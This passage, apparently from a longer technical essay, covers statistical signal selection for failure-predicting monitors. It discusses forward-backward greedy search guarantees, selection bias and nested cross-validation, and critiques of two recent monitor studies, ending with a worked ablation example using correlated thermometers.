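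Landy also explains that a search with backward steps tends to keep one signal from each cluster of near-duplicates, such as one of two thermometers. Removing a signal hurts performance only a little while another from its cluster remains, but removing the last one hurts it a lot.

### Why FoBa stops

A removal can raise the loss, so the argument from strict improvement doesn't cover FoBa. Zhang's argument relies on the half-gain rule instead.

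Each removal can be paired with the most recent addition that brought the set to the size it had just before the removal. For instance, a removal that shrinks the set from three signals to two is paired with the latest addition that grew it from two to three. No addition is paired with two removals, because the set has to grow to three again before it can shrink from three again.

Every addition that FoBa keeps lowers the loss by more than ε. Any paired removal raises the loss by at most half of that reduction, and refitting afterward cannot raise it further. So each addition lowers the loss by more than ε/2, even after any paired removal. The loss starts at R(0), its value with no signals, and cannot fall below zero, so FoBa makes fewer than 2R(0)/ε additions. It cannot make more removals than additions, so it has to stop. On the robot's joint, R(0) is 1 and ε is 0.05, which allows fewer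 than 40 additions, and FoBa made three.

### When it finds the true signals

Finding the right set requires assumptions about the data. Zhang's theorem covers least-squares regression with n cases and d candidate signals, each with an average square of 1. It assumes that the expected label is exactly a weighted sum of k̄ of the signals, with true weights w̄, and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

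The theorem also depends on how close the signals are to duplicating one another, which is measured by ρ(s). This is the smallest average square that a weighted combination of any s of the signals can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Equivalently, it is the smallest eigenvalue among the correlation matrices of all sets of s signals. For two thermometers with a correlation of 0.95, the combination with the smallest average square is their difference, scaled to meet the condition on the weights, and ρ(2) is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If they were exact duplicates, ρ(2) would be 0.

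For a chosen failure probability, set through a number η below 1/3, the theorem has three conditions:

- s is either d or a number that satisfies 8k̄ ≤ s·ρ(s)², which means that small groups of signals are far enough from duplicating one another;
- ε ≥ 64σ² ln(2d/η) / (n·ρ(s)²), so that the stopping threshold is above the noise;
- w̄ⱼ² ≥ 64ε / (25·ρ(s)²) for every true signal j, so that no true signal is too weak to notice.

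Then, with probability above 1 − 3η, FoBa stops with exactly the true signals. The distance between its weights and the true weights is at most σ·√(k̄/(n·ρ(k̄)))·(1 + √(20 ln(1/η))).

Combining the second and third conditions shows how strong a signal has to be:

|w̄ⱼ| ≥ 12.8·σ·√(ln(2d/η)/n) / ρ(s)²

With 40 candidates, 2,000 runs, σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the weight must be at least 0.86 if the signals are uncorrelated in the data. If two candidates have a correlation of 0.95, ρ(s) is at most 0.05, and at 0.05 the required weight rises to 343. Bringing it back down to 0.86 would take 160,000 times as many runs. The theorem gives no guarantee for exact duplicates, since no data can show which of two identical thermometers is the "true" one.

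These conditions are sufficient, but FoBa often succeeds without them. For the robot's joint, ρ(3) is 0.15 and the label has no noise. The theorem then guarantees success if ε is below about 0.0045 on the R² scale, but FoBa succeeds with any ε below 0.061. Some limit on weak signals is unavoidable, though, because no method can reliably tell a weight from zero when the weight is below the noise.

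Zhang tested the algorithm on simulated data with 100 cases and 500 moderately correlated signals, five of which determined the label. Each method had to choose five signals. These are averages over 50 repetitions:

| Method | Wrong signals among the five | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| FoBa | 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Forward selection | 1.8 | 0.52 |
| Lasso | 3.2 | 1.1 |

He chose the correlation to separate the methods. With independent signals, forward selection and the lasso also work well.

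He then predicted Boston house prices from 13 signals and a constant, training on 50 districts and testing on the other 456. FoBa had the lowest training error at every set size and the lowest test error for small sets, and it did best with two or three signals. For larger sets, its test error rose faster than the other methods' did, which Zhang attributed to the wider search. A search that gets closer to the best set for the training data can also overfit more easily.

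### Logistic regression and other smooth losses

Most monitors predict a probability of failure, so least squares is the wrong loss for them. *Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithms for General Convex Smooth Functions over A Cardinality Constraint* (Liu, Fujimaki and Ye, 2014) extends the theory to smooth convex losses, including the one used in logistic regression. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so fitting can't get stuck in a worse one.

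They replace ρ with two limits on curvature. For any change t to at most s of the weights β, the loss Q has to satisfy

½ρ₋(s)·‖t‖² ≤ Q(β + t) − Q(β) − ⟨∇Q(β), t⟩ ≤ ½ρ₊(s)·‖t‖²

The middle expression is the amount by which the loss rises above its tangent. This amount has to grow at least as fast as one parabola and no faster than another. Logistic loss loses curvature as predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so Liu and colleagues bound the weights and add a small penalty on their squares, which preserves some curvature everywhere.

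Let β̄ be the weights with the lowest loss that any k̄ signals can achieve on the data. With a suitable s and stopping threshold, FoBa finds exactly those signals if every nonzero weight satisfies

|β̄ⱼ| ≥ (8ρ₊(1)/ρ₋(s)²)·maxᵢ |∇Q(β̄)ᵢ|

The last factor is the steepest slope of the loss at β̄, which acts as the noise. If some weights are too small, the number of wrong choices grows with the number of weak signals the search misses.

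Liu and colleagues also show that the curvature stays within limits once the number of cases exceeds a constant times k̄ log d, which can be far smaller than the number of candidates. But this result assumes that the signals are uncorrelated or that their columns of data are independent, and a monitor's signals seldom meet either condition. The constants are also large. For least squares, the bound on the iterations needed to find five signals is about 1,600.

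Their paper also reduces the computation needed for the search with a gradient version of FoBa, which adds the signal along which the loss falls most steeply instead of fitting a weight for every candidate. The same guarantees hold. They tested it on 40 motion sensors in one person's home and sorted the person's activities into 14 categories. FoBa reached its lowest error with 14 or 15 sensors, while forward selection needed 17 or 18 to reach the same error.

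With only ten sensors, FoBa recognised the most frequent activities well, including sleeping and using the computer. Raising the number to 15 greatly reduced errors for eating, showering and using the toilet, which were much rarer in the training data. Safety monitors will probably have a similar problem when failures are rare, because a search that minimises average loss can use its few signals to tell apart the common kinds of safe run instead of detecting failures.

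A stronger result is possible if the designer gives up the fixed limit on the number of signals. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2023) trains classifiers to minimize the worst error rate consistent with certain averages estimated from the data. Its algorithm adds and drops signals in batches, and the worst-case error falls until it reaches the value it would have with every signal available. A penalty on large weights, like the lasso's, keeps the set small. The problem stays convex under this penalty, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one, which would no longer be guaranteed under a hard limit of five signals.

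### How much of the best R² greedy search achieves

A designer may not care whether the search finds the true signals, as long as the monitor predicts well. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) compares the R² of the set that forward selection picks with that of the best set of the same size.

Their bound depends on how far the signals depart from diminishing returns. A score is submodular if a signal never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. The robot's joint breaks this rule, since x2 adds 0.06 to x3 alone but 0.22 to x3 and x1 together. The submodularity ratio, γ, measures how badly a score can break it:

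γ = min over L and S of Σ_{x in S} [R²(L + x) − R²(L)] / [R²(L + S) − R²(L)]

L is any subset of the signals the search selects, and S is any group of up to k signals outside L, where k is the budget. The numerator is the sum of the gains from adding each member of S to L separately, and the denominator is the gain from adding them all at once. Das and Kempe prove that forward selection achieves at least 1 − exp(−γ) of the best R².

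Suppose the search has selected the set L, and adding the best k signals would raise its R² by some gap. By the definition of γ, the separate gains of those signals add up to at least γ times the gap, so adding the best single one closes at least γ/k of it. After k steps, at most (1 − γ/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is at most exp(−γ).

On the robot's joint with a budget of two, the ratio is lowest when L = {x3} and S = {x1, x2}. Adding x1 or x2 alone to x3 raises R² by 0.06125, and adding both raises it by 0.28, so γ is 0.1225/0.28 = 0.44. Forward selection is therefore guaranteed at least 1 − exp(−0.44), or about 35%, of the best R². It gets 78%.

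Calculating γ this way means checking every combination of L and S, which is impractical for 40 signals. Das and Kempe therefore show that γ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the signals' correlation matrix. For the joint that eigenvalue is 0.15, which lowers the guarantee to 14%. For two signals with a correlation of 0.95 it is 0.05, and the guarantee is 1 − exp(−0.05), about 5%. Adding candidates to the pool can lower this guarantee but cannot raise it.

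The search's actual performance depends on the label. Suppose the two signals are thermometers and the label is the sum of their readings. Either one alone gives an R² of 0.975, γ is 1, and the guarantee rises to 63%. If the label is the difference between the readings, perhaps because the designer wants to know which side of the room is warming, each thermometer alone gives an R² of only 0.025, although together they give 1. The ratio γ is then 0.05, equal to the eigenvalue. With no other candidates, the search would still select both thermometers, but almost any decoy would score higher than either one at the first step.

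Most labels are closer to the sum than to the difference. This helps explain why greedy search often does well on highly correlated data. In Das and Kempe's experiments, the correlation matrices were close to singular because some signals were almost exact combinations of others, but γ was much larger than the smallest eigenvalue. The best earlier guarantees for this problem usually failed once any two signals had a correlation much above 1/k, which is 0.1 for a budget of ten.

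Das and Kempe (2018), in *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications*, also cover the case where a designer wants the fewest signals that reach a target score. If γ is well above zero, greedy search selects at most about log n times the minimum number of signals, where n is the number of candidates. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, extended the original bound from linear regression to other losses with limits on their curvature. *Sparse Optimization on General Atomic Sets* (2019) proves that a forward search keeps its guarantee of this type when backward steps are added.

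### What carries over to neural-network monitors

A search with fixed scores must also stop when the model is a neural network, as long as the designer stores one score for each set of signals. FoBa's half-gain rule needs a small change because Zhang's argument assumes that refitting finds the lowest loss a set allows, while retraining a network may end at a higher loss than the old weights gave. The designer should retrain before accepting a removal, and reject the removal if the retrained network's loss has risen by more than half the matching gain.

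The recovery theorems don't carry over to networks with hidden layers, because they assume a model with one weight per signal and a convex loss. Das and Kempe's argument works for any score that never falls when a signal is added, but a network's score on held-out data can fall. Networks can also learn labels for which the guarantee is useless. In the two-coin example, the signals improve the score only when both are included, so γ is 0 and the search may achieve 0% of the best score.

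*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a recovery guarantee for neural networks, though for a statistical method rather than a greedy search. The method finds the true inputs with high probability if each has large enough weights in the network's first layer. The number of cases has to grow with the square of the number of candidates. That square is 1,600 for 40 signals and about 17 million for a layer of 4,096 activations, and the number of cases needed is a constant multiple of it.

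A linear activation probe is an exception. It is a logistic regression trained on a neural network's internal activations, so the results of Liu and colleagues can apply to it. Correlation is again the difficulty, because two activations that nearly duplicate each other bring ρ₋ close to zero.

### Early dropping, a cheaper search

Much of the work in forward selection is retesting candidates that have shown no promise. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos avoid most of it by discarding, after each addition, every candidate that would not improve the current set. Their search continues with the remaining candidates until none are left. A further run can then reconsider the discarded candidates while keeping the selected ones. The last step is backward elimination. Early dropping also gives useless signals fewer chances to be selected by chance.

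The search may drop a signal that becomes useful only later. Suppose one sensor reads the danger level plus a disturbance, and a second reads only the disturbance. On its own, the second sensor carries no information about the danger, so the search may drop it at once. But once the search has selected the first sensor, the designer could subtract the second reading from the first to recover the danger level exactly. The search finds this combination only on a second run.

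If runs continue until nothing changes, the final set is minimal, as with ordinary forward-backward selection. Under stronger assumptions, Borboudakis and Tsamardinos prove that two runs find the label's Markov blanket, the smallest set of signals that makes all the others uninformative. They assume that the tests never err and that a Bayesian network, a diagram of direct dependences, represents all the independences in the data and no others. If some relevant variables are unobserved, the search may need more runs. Exact duplicates break the second assumption, because either copy makes the other uninformative and the blanket is no longer unique.

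They compared the variants on twelve datasets. One or two runs needed roughly a tenth to a hundredth as many tests as standard forward-backward selection, and unlimited runs typically needed 25% to 30% as many. The table gives results for two of the datasets. The first, on musk molecules, has 166 candidate signals. The second, on a protein called p53, has 5,408. Only about 1% of its cases are positive, so it is closer to the problem of rare failures.

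| Method | Musk: AUROC | Musk: signals kept | p53: AUROC | p53: signals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early dropping, one run | 0.930 | 23.4 | 0.950 | 24.3 |
| Early dropping, two runs | 0.947 | 35.4 | 0.950 | 45.4 |
| Early dropping, unlimited runs | 0.969 | 82.5 | 0.947 | 72.1 |
| Standard forward-backward | 0.969 | 78.4 | 0.951 | 59.5 |
| Lasso | 0.973 | 128.7 | 0.963 | 114.6 |

Early dropping did the most damage on the Musk dataset. On p53, a single run nearly matched the standard search with fewer than half as many signals. The lasso had the best average rank for AUROC over the twelve datasets, but it usually kept far more signals. When Borboudakis and Tsamardinos limited it to the same number as the greedy searches, the methods performed about equally well on most datasets. The lasso did better on the main exception, a dataset with only 200 cases for 10,000 candidate signals.

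## Selection experiments on noise: how the search overfits

Under Zhang's conditions, greedy search stops once it has selected the right signals. But its scores come from a limited number of runs, and when few of those runs are failures, much of the difference between two sets' scores is due to chance.

### The largest of many noisy scores

Suppose a designer has 200 runs of a robot, 20 of them failures, and compares 20 sets of signals by cross-validated AUROC. Suppose also that the sets are equally good, each with a true AUROC of 0.75. Hanley and McNeil's formula from 1982 gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, for an AUROC of A measured on m failures and n successes:

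SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ is the chance that two random failures both score above one random success, approximately A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random failure scores above two random successes, approximately 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643, so the three terms in the brackets are 0.19, 0.71 and 14.38. Dividing their sum by 3,600 gives 0.0042, and the square root of that is 0.065.

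The last term dominates, and it depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Ten times as many successful runs would reduce the standard error only to 0.064, while four times as many runs of both kinds would halve its current value.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The set with the highest score among the 20 will therefore appear about 1.87 × 0.065 = 0.12 better than it is, with an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.75. The expected bias would be 0.04 with two sets and 0.18 with 200.

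Cross-validation doesn't prevent this. It tests each monitor on runs the monitor did not train on, so each score, taken alone, is a fair estimate. The bias arises when the designer uses those scores to pick the best-scoring monitor and then reports that same score.

The real bias is usually smaller than 0.12 because the errors are not independent. The designer scores every set on the same 20 failures. If those failures happen to be easy to detect, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help any one set to win. Only the part of the error that differs between sets can do that. If the errors of any two sets have a correlation of ρ, that part has a standard deviation of 0.065 × √(1 − ρ):

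| Correlation between the errors | Expected bias of the best of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 |

Neighbouring sets in a greedy search share most of their signals, so their errors will be highly correlated. But the search selects the best-scoring set at every step, starting from the previous selection, so gains due to chance can add up. An apparent gain of 0.03 is also enough to get a useless signal selected.

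The bias is largest when the candidates are nearly equal. If one set is better than the rest by 0.3, it will nearly always score highest because it is better, and its score will need little correction. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) extends the argument to any choice that optimizes a score on a finite sample. For a monitor, these choices include the alarm threshold and the training settings as well as the signals.

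### Near-perfect accuracy on random labels

This problem is severe in studies that diagnose cancer from gene activity, which have tens of tissue samples and thousands of candidate inputs. Around 2001, several teams reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tissue with almost no errors. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) reanalysed two of the datasets. One had 62 colon samples, 40 of them tumours, with measurements of 2,000 genes. The other had 72 samples from two types of leukaemia, with measurements of 7,129 genes.

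The study compared two estimates of the classifier's error. The internal estimate leaves out one sample at a time, trains the classifier on the rest and tests it on the one left out, but the genes have already been chosen using every sample, including that one. The external estimate divides the samples into ten parts, leaves out one part at a time, and repeats the whole gene selection using only the nine parts that train the classifier.

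With forward selection and a linear classifier, the internal error on the colon data was lowest, at 6.5%, with three genes. The external error was about 15% once the set had more than seven genes. On the leukaemia data, three genes gave an internal error of zero, while the external error was about 5%.

Ambroise and McLachlan also checked the external estimate against samples not used in selection. They split the colon data in half 50 times, ran backward elimination of genes on one half with a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes), and tested on the other half. Across all set sizes, the lowest average test error was 17.5%, at 26 genes. The external estimate was close to the average test errors.

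Then they shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so that no gene could predict them except by chance, and repeated the backward elimination on 20 shuffled versions. The internal error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The external error was between 40% and 45%, about what guessing would give. The low internal error is not surprising with 2,000 candidate genes and 62 samples. If the genes varied independently, the one that best matched the random labels would probably have a correlation with them above 0.4.

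Holding back a test set does not help if it has already been used for selection. One of the earlier teams averaged the test error over 200 random splits of the data, but chose its three genes on all the samples before making any of the splits. It reported an error of 10.7% on the colon data. Correcting for this raised the error to roughly 15%.

The bias also almost disappeared when Ambroise and McLachlan deleted six colon samples whose labels were in doubt, and the internal and external estimates then nearly agreed. They did not find this reassuring, because any classifier will look good once the hard cases are removed. A monitor's designer who discards ambiguous failures before training will get misleadingly good estimates for the same reason.

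A designer can repeat the shuffled-label test on any monitor. The test needs no additional examples of failures, but the designer must rerun the full search for each shuffle. If the search reaches an AUROC of 0.70 on shuffled labels, then 0.75 on the real labels is weak evidence that the signals work.

The same bias arises when researchers choose among methods instead of inputs. Boulesteix and Strobl ran 124 classifier variants on real and modified gene data to measure how misleading it is to report only the best result. They attribute this practice partly to pressure to publish and pressure from clients.

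### Searching harder

A more thorough search compares more sets, so it has more chances to find one that scores well by luck. Reunanen (2003), in *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods*, tested whether this explained the reported advantages of thorough searches. He studied forward selection and floating selection, which, after each addition, keeps removing variables as long as each removal gives a better set than the best found so far at that size. Researchers had been comparing such methods by the cross-validated scores of the sets they found. Reunanen showed that these scores could not rank the methods reliably, and that some claims for the more exhaustive searches failed on independent test sets. Similarly, best-first search did no better than hill-climbing on Kohavi and John's real datasets.

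Researchers often find that accuracy peaks at a certain number of inputs and then declines, so that some small set beats the full set. Reunanen's *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size* argues that this peak may often be an artefact of having no independent test set. The search tries many of the possible sets of ten inputs and keeps the one with the highest score, which is partly due to chance, while there is only one full set to try.

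One remedy is to stop the search before it overfits. *Overfitting in Wrapper-Based Feature Subset Selection: The Harder You Try the Worse it Gets* (Cunningham and Loughrey, 2005) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate sets and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. As the search visited more sets, it became more likely to find one with a high internal score but poor accuracy on new data. The paper's modified algorithm, GAWES, stops early and found sets that did better on new data. *Using Early-Stopping to Avoid Overfitting in Wrapper-Based Feature Selection Employing Stochastic Search* (Loughrey, 2005) reported an improvement "in most cases" for two kinds of random search.

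To find the stopping point, a designer can run the search several times, holding back a different part of the data each time, and note when accuracy on that part begins to fall. The designer then runs a final search on all the data and stops it at about that point. With 20 failures split into five parts, each part contains only four, so the point at which accuracy seems to fall will be largely due to chance. The method also suits forward selection poorly, because stopping after three steps limits the monitor to three signals.

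A simpler way to reduce overfitting is to consider fewer candidates. Guetlein and co-authors limited the number that forward selection tries at each step. Accuracy remained competitive, and the search was faster and overfitted less. A designer who knows how the robot fails can also delete implausible signals before the search begins. This requires no data, so it uses up no recorded failures, but it may remove a signal that nobody expected to matter.

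### A holdout set that stops being independent

Even a proper test set loses its independence if a team keeps checking its choice of signals on the test runs and revising that choice, because after enough rounds the test runs have become selection data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this overfitting on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random inputs and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases. Their simulated analyst kept an input only if its correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign in both. The classifier then added up the 500 best inputs, reversing the sign of those with negative correlations. Its accuracy was about 63% on both sets and 50% on new cases.

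The 63% figure can be worked out by hand. With 10,000 cases, a useless input's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the analyst requires an absolute correlation of at least 0.01, about 31.7% of the inputs qualify in the training data. Of those, 15.9% also qualify in the holdout data with the same sign, which leaves about 500 of the 10,000 inputs.

The surviving inputs have an average correlation of 0.015 in the holdout data, because the filter removed all the smaller correlations. In the sum of 500 inputs, these correlations shift the total toward the correct label by 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6. The total has a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4, so its mean is 7.6/22.4 = 0.34 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable with that mean is positive 63% of the time.

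The remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. Each time the analyst asks for a quantity, such as an input's correlation or a classifier's accuracy, the program calculates it on the training set and the holdout set. If the two values agree within a slightly randomized margin, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout cases. If they disagree, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. Only disagreements count toward the limit on reusing the holdout set, and after a fixed number of them the analyst needs new data.

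With a margin of 0.04 in this experiment, an input's two correlations would nearly always agree, so the analyst would choose inputs on the training data alone. The resulting classifier would score about 70% in training and about 50% on the holdout set. Because these scores differ so much, the program would return a value near 50%, and the analyst would learn that the classifier was useless.

The method needs far more data than most monitors have. In the example, the margin is four times the standard error of a correlation. For an AUROC measured on 20 failures, four standard errors is 0.26, so overfitting smaller than that could go undetected. Designers with so few failures can log each use of the test runs and collect new failures before making a final claim.

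### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation puts the entire search inside a second loop of cross-validation, as Ambroise and McLachlan did with their external estimate. With five parts in each loop, it works like this:

1. Divide the runs into five outer parts, and set the first aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other four parts. Divide them into five inner parts to score the candidate sets, and make every choice here, including the number of signals and the training settings.
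3. Train a monitor on all four parts with the winning set, and test it on the outer part that was set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other outer parts set aside, and average the five test scores.
5. Run the search once more on all the runs to build the monitor that will be used.

The average in step 4 estimates how well the search procedure works, not how good a particular set is, because the five searches may well choose different sets and the final search may choose yet another. The estimate is usually slightly pessimistic because each search uses only four-fifths of the runs.

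Any scaling of the signals, filling in of missing values or preliminary filtering that uses the labels also belongs inside the loop. Ambroise and McLachlan broke this rule once to save time, narrowing each dataset to 400 genes before a forward search, and acknowledged that this left a small bias.

A subtler mistake is to record the outer score for every set size and report the highest, because the outer scores have then helped choose the size. Reunanen points out in *Less Biased Measurement of Feature Selection Benefits* that a straightforward outer loop can still give biased estimates. The designer has to choose the size in the inner loop, before anyone looks at the outer scores.

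The computation grows in proportion to the number of outer parts. The forward search that started from 40 candidates and stopped at five signals took 1,125 trainings. Running five outer searches and the final one takes 6,750 trainings, or nearly five days if each training takes a minute.

The larger drawback of nested cross-validation is that it leaves fewer failures for the search. With 20 failures, each outer part has four, which leaves 16 for the search. The standard error of the scores that guide the search rises from 0.065 to 0.073, and each inner part contains only three or four failures. Nested cross-validation also removes the bias but not the noise, so an AUROC of 0.75 would still have a rough 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.88.

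A single test set would be worse. If the designer set aside half of the runs, the search would have 10 failures to learn from, and the standard error of the final score would be 0.092. Nested cross-validation is usually better when failures are this rare, because it uses each failure in one test and in the searches for the other four parts.

### Splitting by task or episode

All of these methods assume that the runs in one part of the data are independent of the runs in another. Data from monitored systems often break this assumption. One failed drive can produce hundreds of rows, one for each time step. If a random split puts some of these rows in the training set and others in the test set, the monitor can learn to recognise that drive. Similarly, when a software agent attempts one task many times, the monitor can learn to recognise a task the agent usually fails, and so predict the outcome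 without detecting anything going wrong.

The remedy is to keep all the rows from one episode in the same part, in both the inner and outer loops, and to do the same with all the attempts at one task if the monitor will be used on new tasks. If the inner loop splits at random, the search will favour signals that identify the task, and the outer loop will reveal the overfitting only after the search has selected them.

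Grouping by task can reveal how little independent data there is. Suppose the 20 failures come from five tasks, with four failures each, and failures on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of failures by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 failures count as about eight independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.065 to about 0.10. Some parts may also have no failures, which leaves their AUROC undefined. The designer can use fewer parts or spread the tasks with failures evenly among them, but the failures still come from only five tasks.

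### Whether the same signals come back

A good estimate of accuracy doesn't show that the chosen signals are the right ones. Kuncheva and Rodriguez (2018), in *On feature selection protocols for very low-sample-size data*, warn that the selected set may be an artefact. A direct check is to repeat the search on many resamples of the data and count how often each signal is selected. With thousands of genes to choose from, Ambroise and McLachlan expected that a search on a reduced sample would generally select at most a few of the same genes as the original search.

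Some overlap will occur by chance. Two random sets of five signals from 40 candidates share 5 × 5/40 = 0.625 signals on average. For two sets of k signals chosen from d candidates, with r in common, a corrected measure is

stability = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 on average for random ones. If two sets of five share three signals, it is (3 − 0.625)/(5 − 0.625) = 0.54.

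Correlated signals make this measure misleading. If the search selects one thermometer in some resamples and the other in the rest, each looks unreliable, even though the search selected a temperature reading every time. Counting the two as one signal fixes this, but only if the designer has already noticed that they are duplicates.

Resampling also reduces the number of distinct failures available to the search. A bootstrap sample draws 200 runs at random from the original 200, with replacement, and contains on average about 13 of the 20 distinct failures. Some appear more than once, and cross-validation must keep all copies of a run in the same fold, or the monitor will be tested on runs it was trained on. Drawing half of the runs without replacement avoids the copies but leaves ten failures. Both methods give the search fewer distinct runs than the full data set does, so low stability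 may partly reflect the missing runs.

### A detector that scored higher without one of its inputs

Recent work on monitors has some of the same weaknesses. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trained a detector to predict when an image classifier is wrong. The classifier sorts small pictures into ten categories and is right 94% of the time. The detector reads three blocks of signals at five points inside the classifier. The first block is 64 numbers from a short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which measures how strong different frequencies are along the activations. The second is 32 numbers from a wavelet transform, which does something similar at several scales. The third is 16 summary statistics, such as the mean and variance.

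Arunan J removed each block in turn and retrained the detector:

| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All three blocks | 90.9% |
| Without the STFT | 95.8% |
| Without the wavelets | 87.1% |
| Without the statistics | 88.3% |

The paper's main idea, that frequencies shift more between layers when the classifier is about to make a mistake, is based on the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). But the detector scored 4.9 points higher without the STFT. Arunan J advises caution, because the versions trained for different numbers of epochs (passes through the data) and the rise may reflect training dynamics or overfitting.

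Another reason to treat the paper's main results with caution is that all the ablations used one random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. With all three blocks, the detector scored 90.9% on that seed, 96.2% on a second and 50.0%, which is chance, on a third. With the same inputs, the two successful seeds differ by 5.3 points, more than the gain from removing the STFT. The losses from removing the other two blocks, 3.8 and 2.6 points, are smaller still, so they only weakly support Arunan J's conclusion that the wavelets and the statistics contribute consistently.

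The standard deviation over the three seeds is 25.3 points. If that is typical, each version would need about 200 seeds to bring the standard error of the difference between two versions down to 2.5 points. It would be more sensible to find out why training sometimes fails completely, and then compare the versions on ten or twenty seeds. This would take more computation but wouldn't require collecting more failures.

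The same validation set supplied the first training examples, determined when to stop training, and provided the reported scores. Arunan J does not describe dividing it between these uses. Stopping at the best validation score means choosing among many noisy scores, and a version that trains for more epochs has more of them to choose from.

### Cutting 245 inputs to 25

Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, trained classifiers to predict whether groups of language-model agents working together on a problem would give a correct final answer. The data cover 44,780 runs. Most of the 245 inputs summarize the entropy of the agents' word choices, by agent, by round and over the whole run.

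Many of these inputs overlap by design, so the team tested how many were necessary. They used recursive elimination with five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly training a random forest and discarding the least important inputs. Accuracy peaked at 86.77% with 25 inputs, compared with 85.85% with all 245.

Zhao and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of inputs on the same folds they used to score it. They call 25 inputs optimal because the cross-validated curve peaks there, and they report the curve's height at that point. They don't mention a separate test set when they describe the elimination. If they repeated the elimination for each fold, using only that fold's training data, they used the test folds only to choose the number of inputs, and the bias is probably small. If they ran the elimination once on all the data before scoring the folds, they made the error that Ambroise and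 McLachlan described.

It is unclear whether the peak is real, because the runs may not be independent. The same questions went through five language models and, in most cases, five ways of organizing the agents, so each question appears about 25 times. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the accuracy would be 0.16 points, far less than the 0.92-point gain. But if all the runs on a question tended to succeed or fail together, the data would be equivalent to only about 1,800 independent cases, and the standard error would be up to 0.8 points. Comparing both sets of inputs on the same runs cancels only part of this error.

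The repeated questions cause a more serious problem if runs on the same question are split across folds. Zhao and colleagues balanced the folds of their main classifier by outcome, but do not mention keeping these runs together. Seventeen inputs describe the entropy of a single model's answer to the question or compare the group with it, and some of these are probably identical for all five ways of organizing the agents. A forest could use those values to identify the question. In a random five-fold split, the chance that the other four runs on a question all fall in the same test fold as a given run is (1/5)⁴, or 0.16%, so the training data would nearly always contain at least one of them. When the team removed single inputs from the full set, performance fell most without the length of the single model's answer, which could indicate the question's difficulty, identify the question, or do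 both.

They also used the classifier to choose the best of three new runs, freezing it beforehand to rule out leakage. This kept the new runs out of its training data, but not the questions, which came from the same benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, the classifier's choice was correct 60.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for a random choice. A test on new questions would show whether even this small gain carries over.

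Another of the 245 inputs records whether the single model answered correctly. It ranked first in most of the team's importance measures, but a deployed monitor could not use it, because computing it requires the right answer. Removing the four inputs in this group lowered the main classifier's accuracy from 91.6% to 80.7% for one family of language models and from 81.2% to 74.5% for the other.

Zhao and colleagues rely very little on the set of 25. They wanted to cover many aspects of entropy rather than find the smallest useful set, so they kept all the inputs for their classifier and took the flat curve as evidence that the redundancy did no harm. They also compared importance rankings from several methods and found them remarkably consistent. But when the forest's ranking was averaged with that of logistic regression, the input in fourth place had an average rank of 23, so the two methods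 disagreed considerably beyond the first few inputs.

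## Three signals, two nearly identical: how ablation reverses a ranking

Importance rankings can disagree by chance, but a ranking can also mislead when chance plays no part. In the following example, which assumes unlimited data and a perfectly fitted monitor, removing one signal at a time still ranks the less informative source first.

### The calculation

Suppose a monitor for a robot's motor reads two thermometers, A and A′, and a vibration sensor, B. The designer rescales the three signals and the danger label to mean 0 and variance 1. The thermometers have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the label. The vibration sensor is independent of both thermometers and has a correlation of 0.4 with the label. The monitor is a linear regression with mean squared error as its loss.

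The regression weights have to reproduce these covariances:

- w(A) + 0.95 w(A′) = 0.6
- 0.95 w(A) + w(A′) = 0.6
- w(B) = 0.4

The thermometers get equal weights by symmetry, so each weight is 0.6/1.95 = 0.308. The variance the monitor explains is the sum of each signal's weight times the signal's covariance with the label, which is 0.185 + 0.185 + 0.16 = 0.529.

| | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
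| Weight in the monitor | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.4 |
| Variance explained by the signal alone | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Rise in loss, drop-and-retrain | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.16 |
| Rise in loss, permute-and-predict | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

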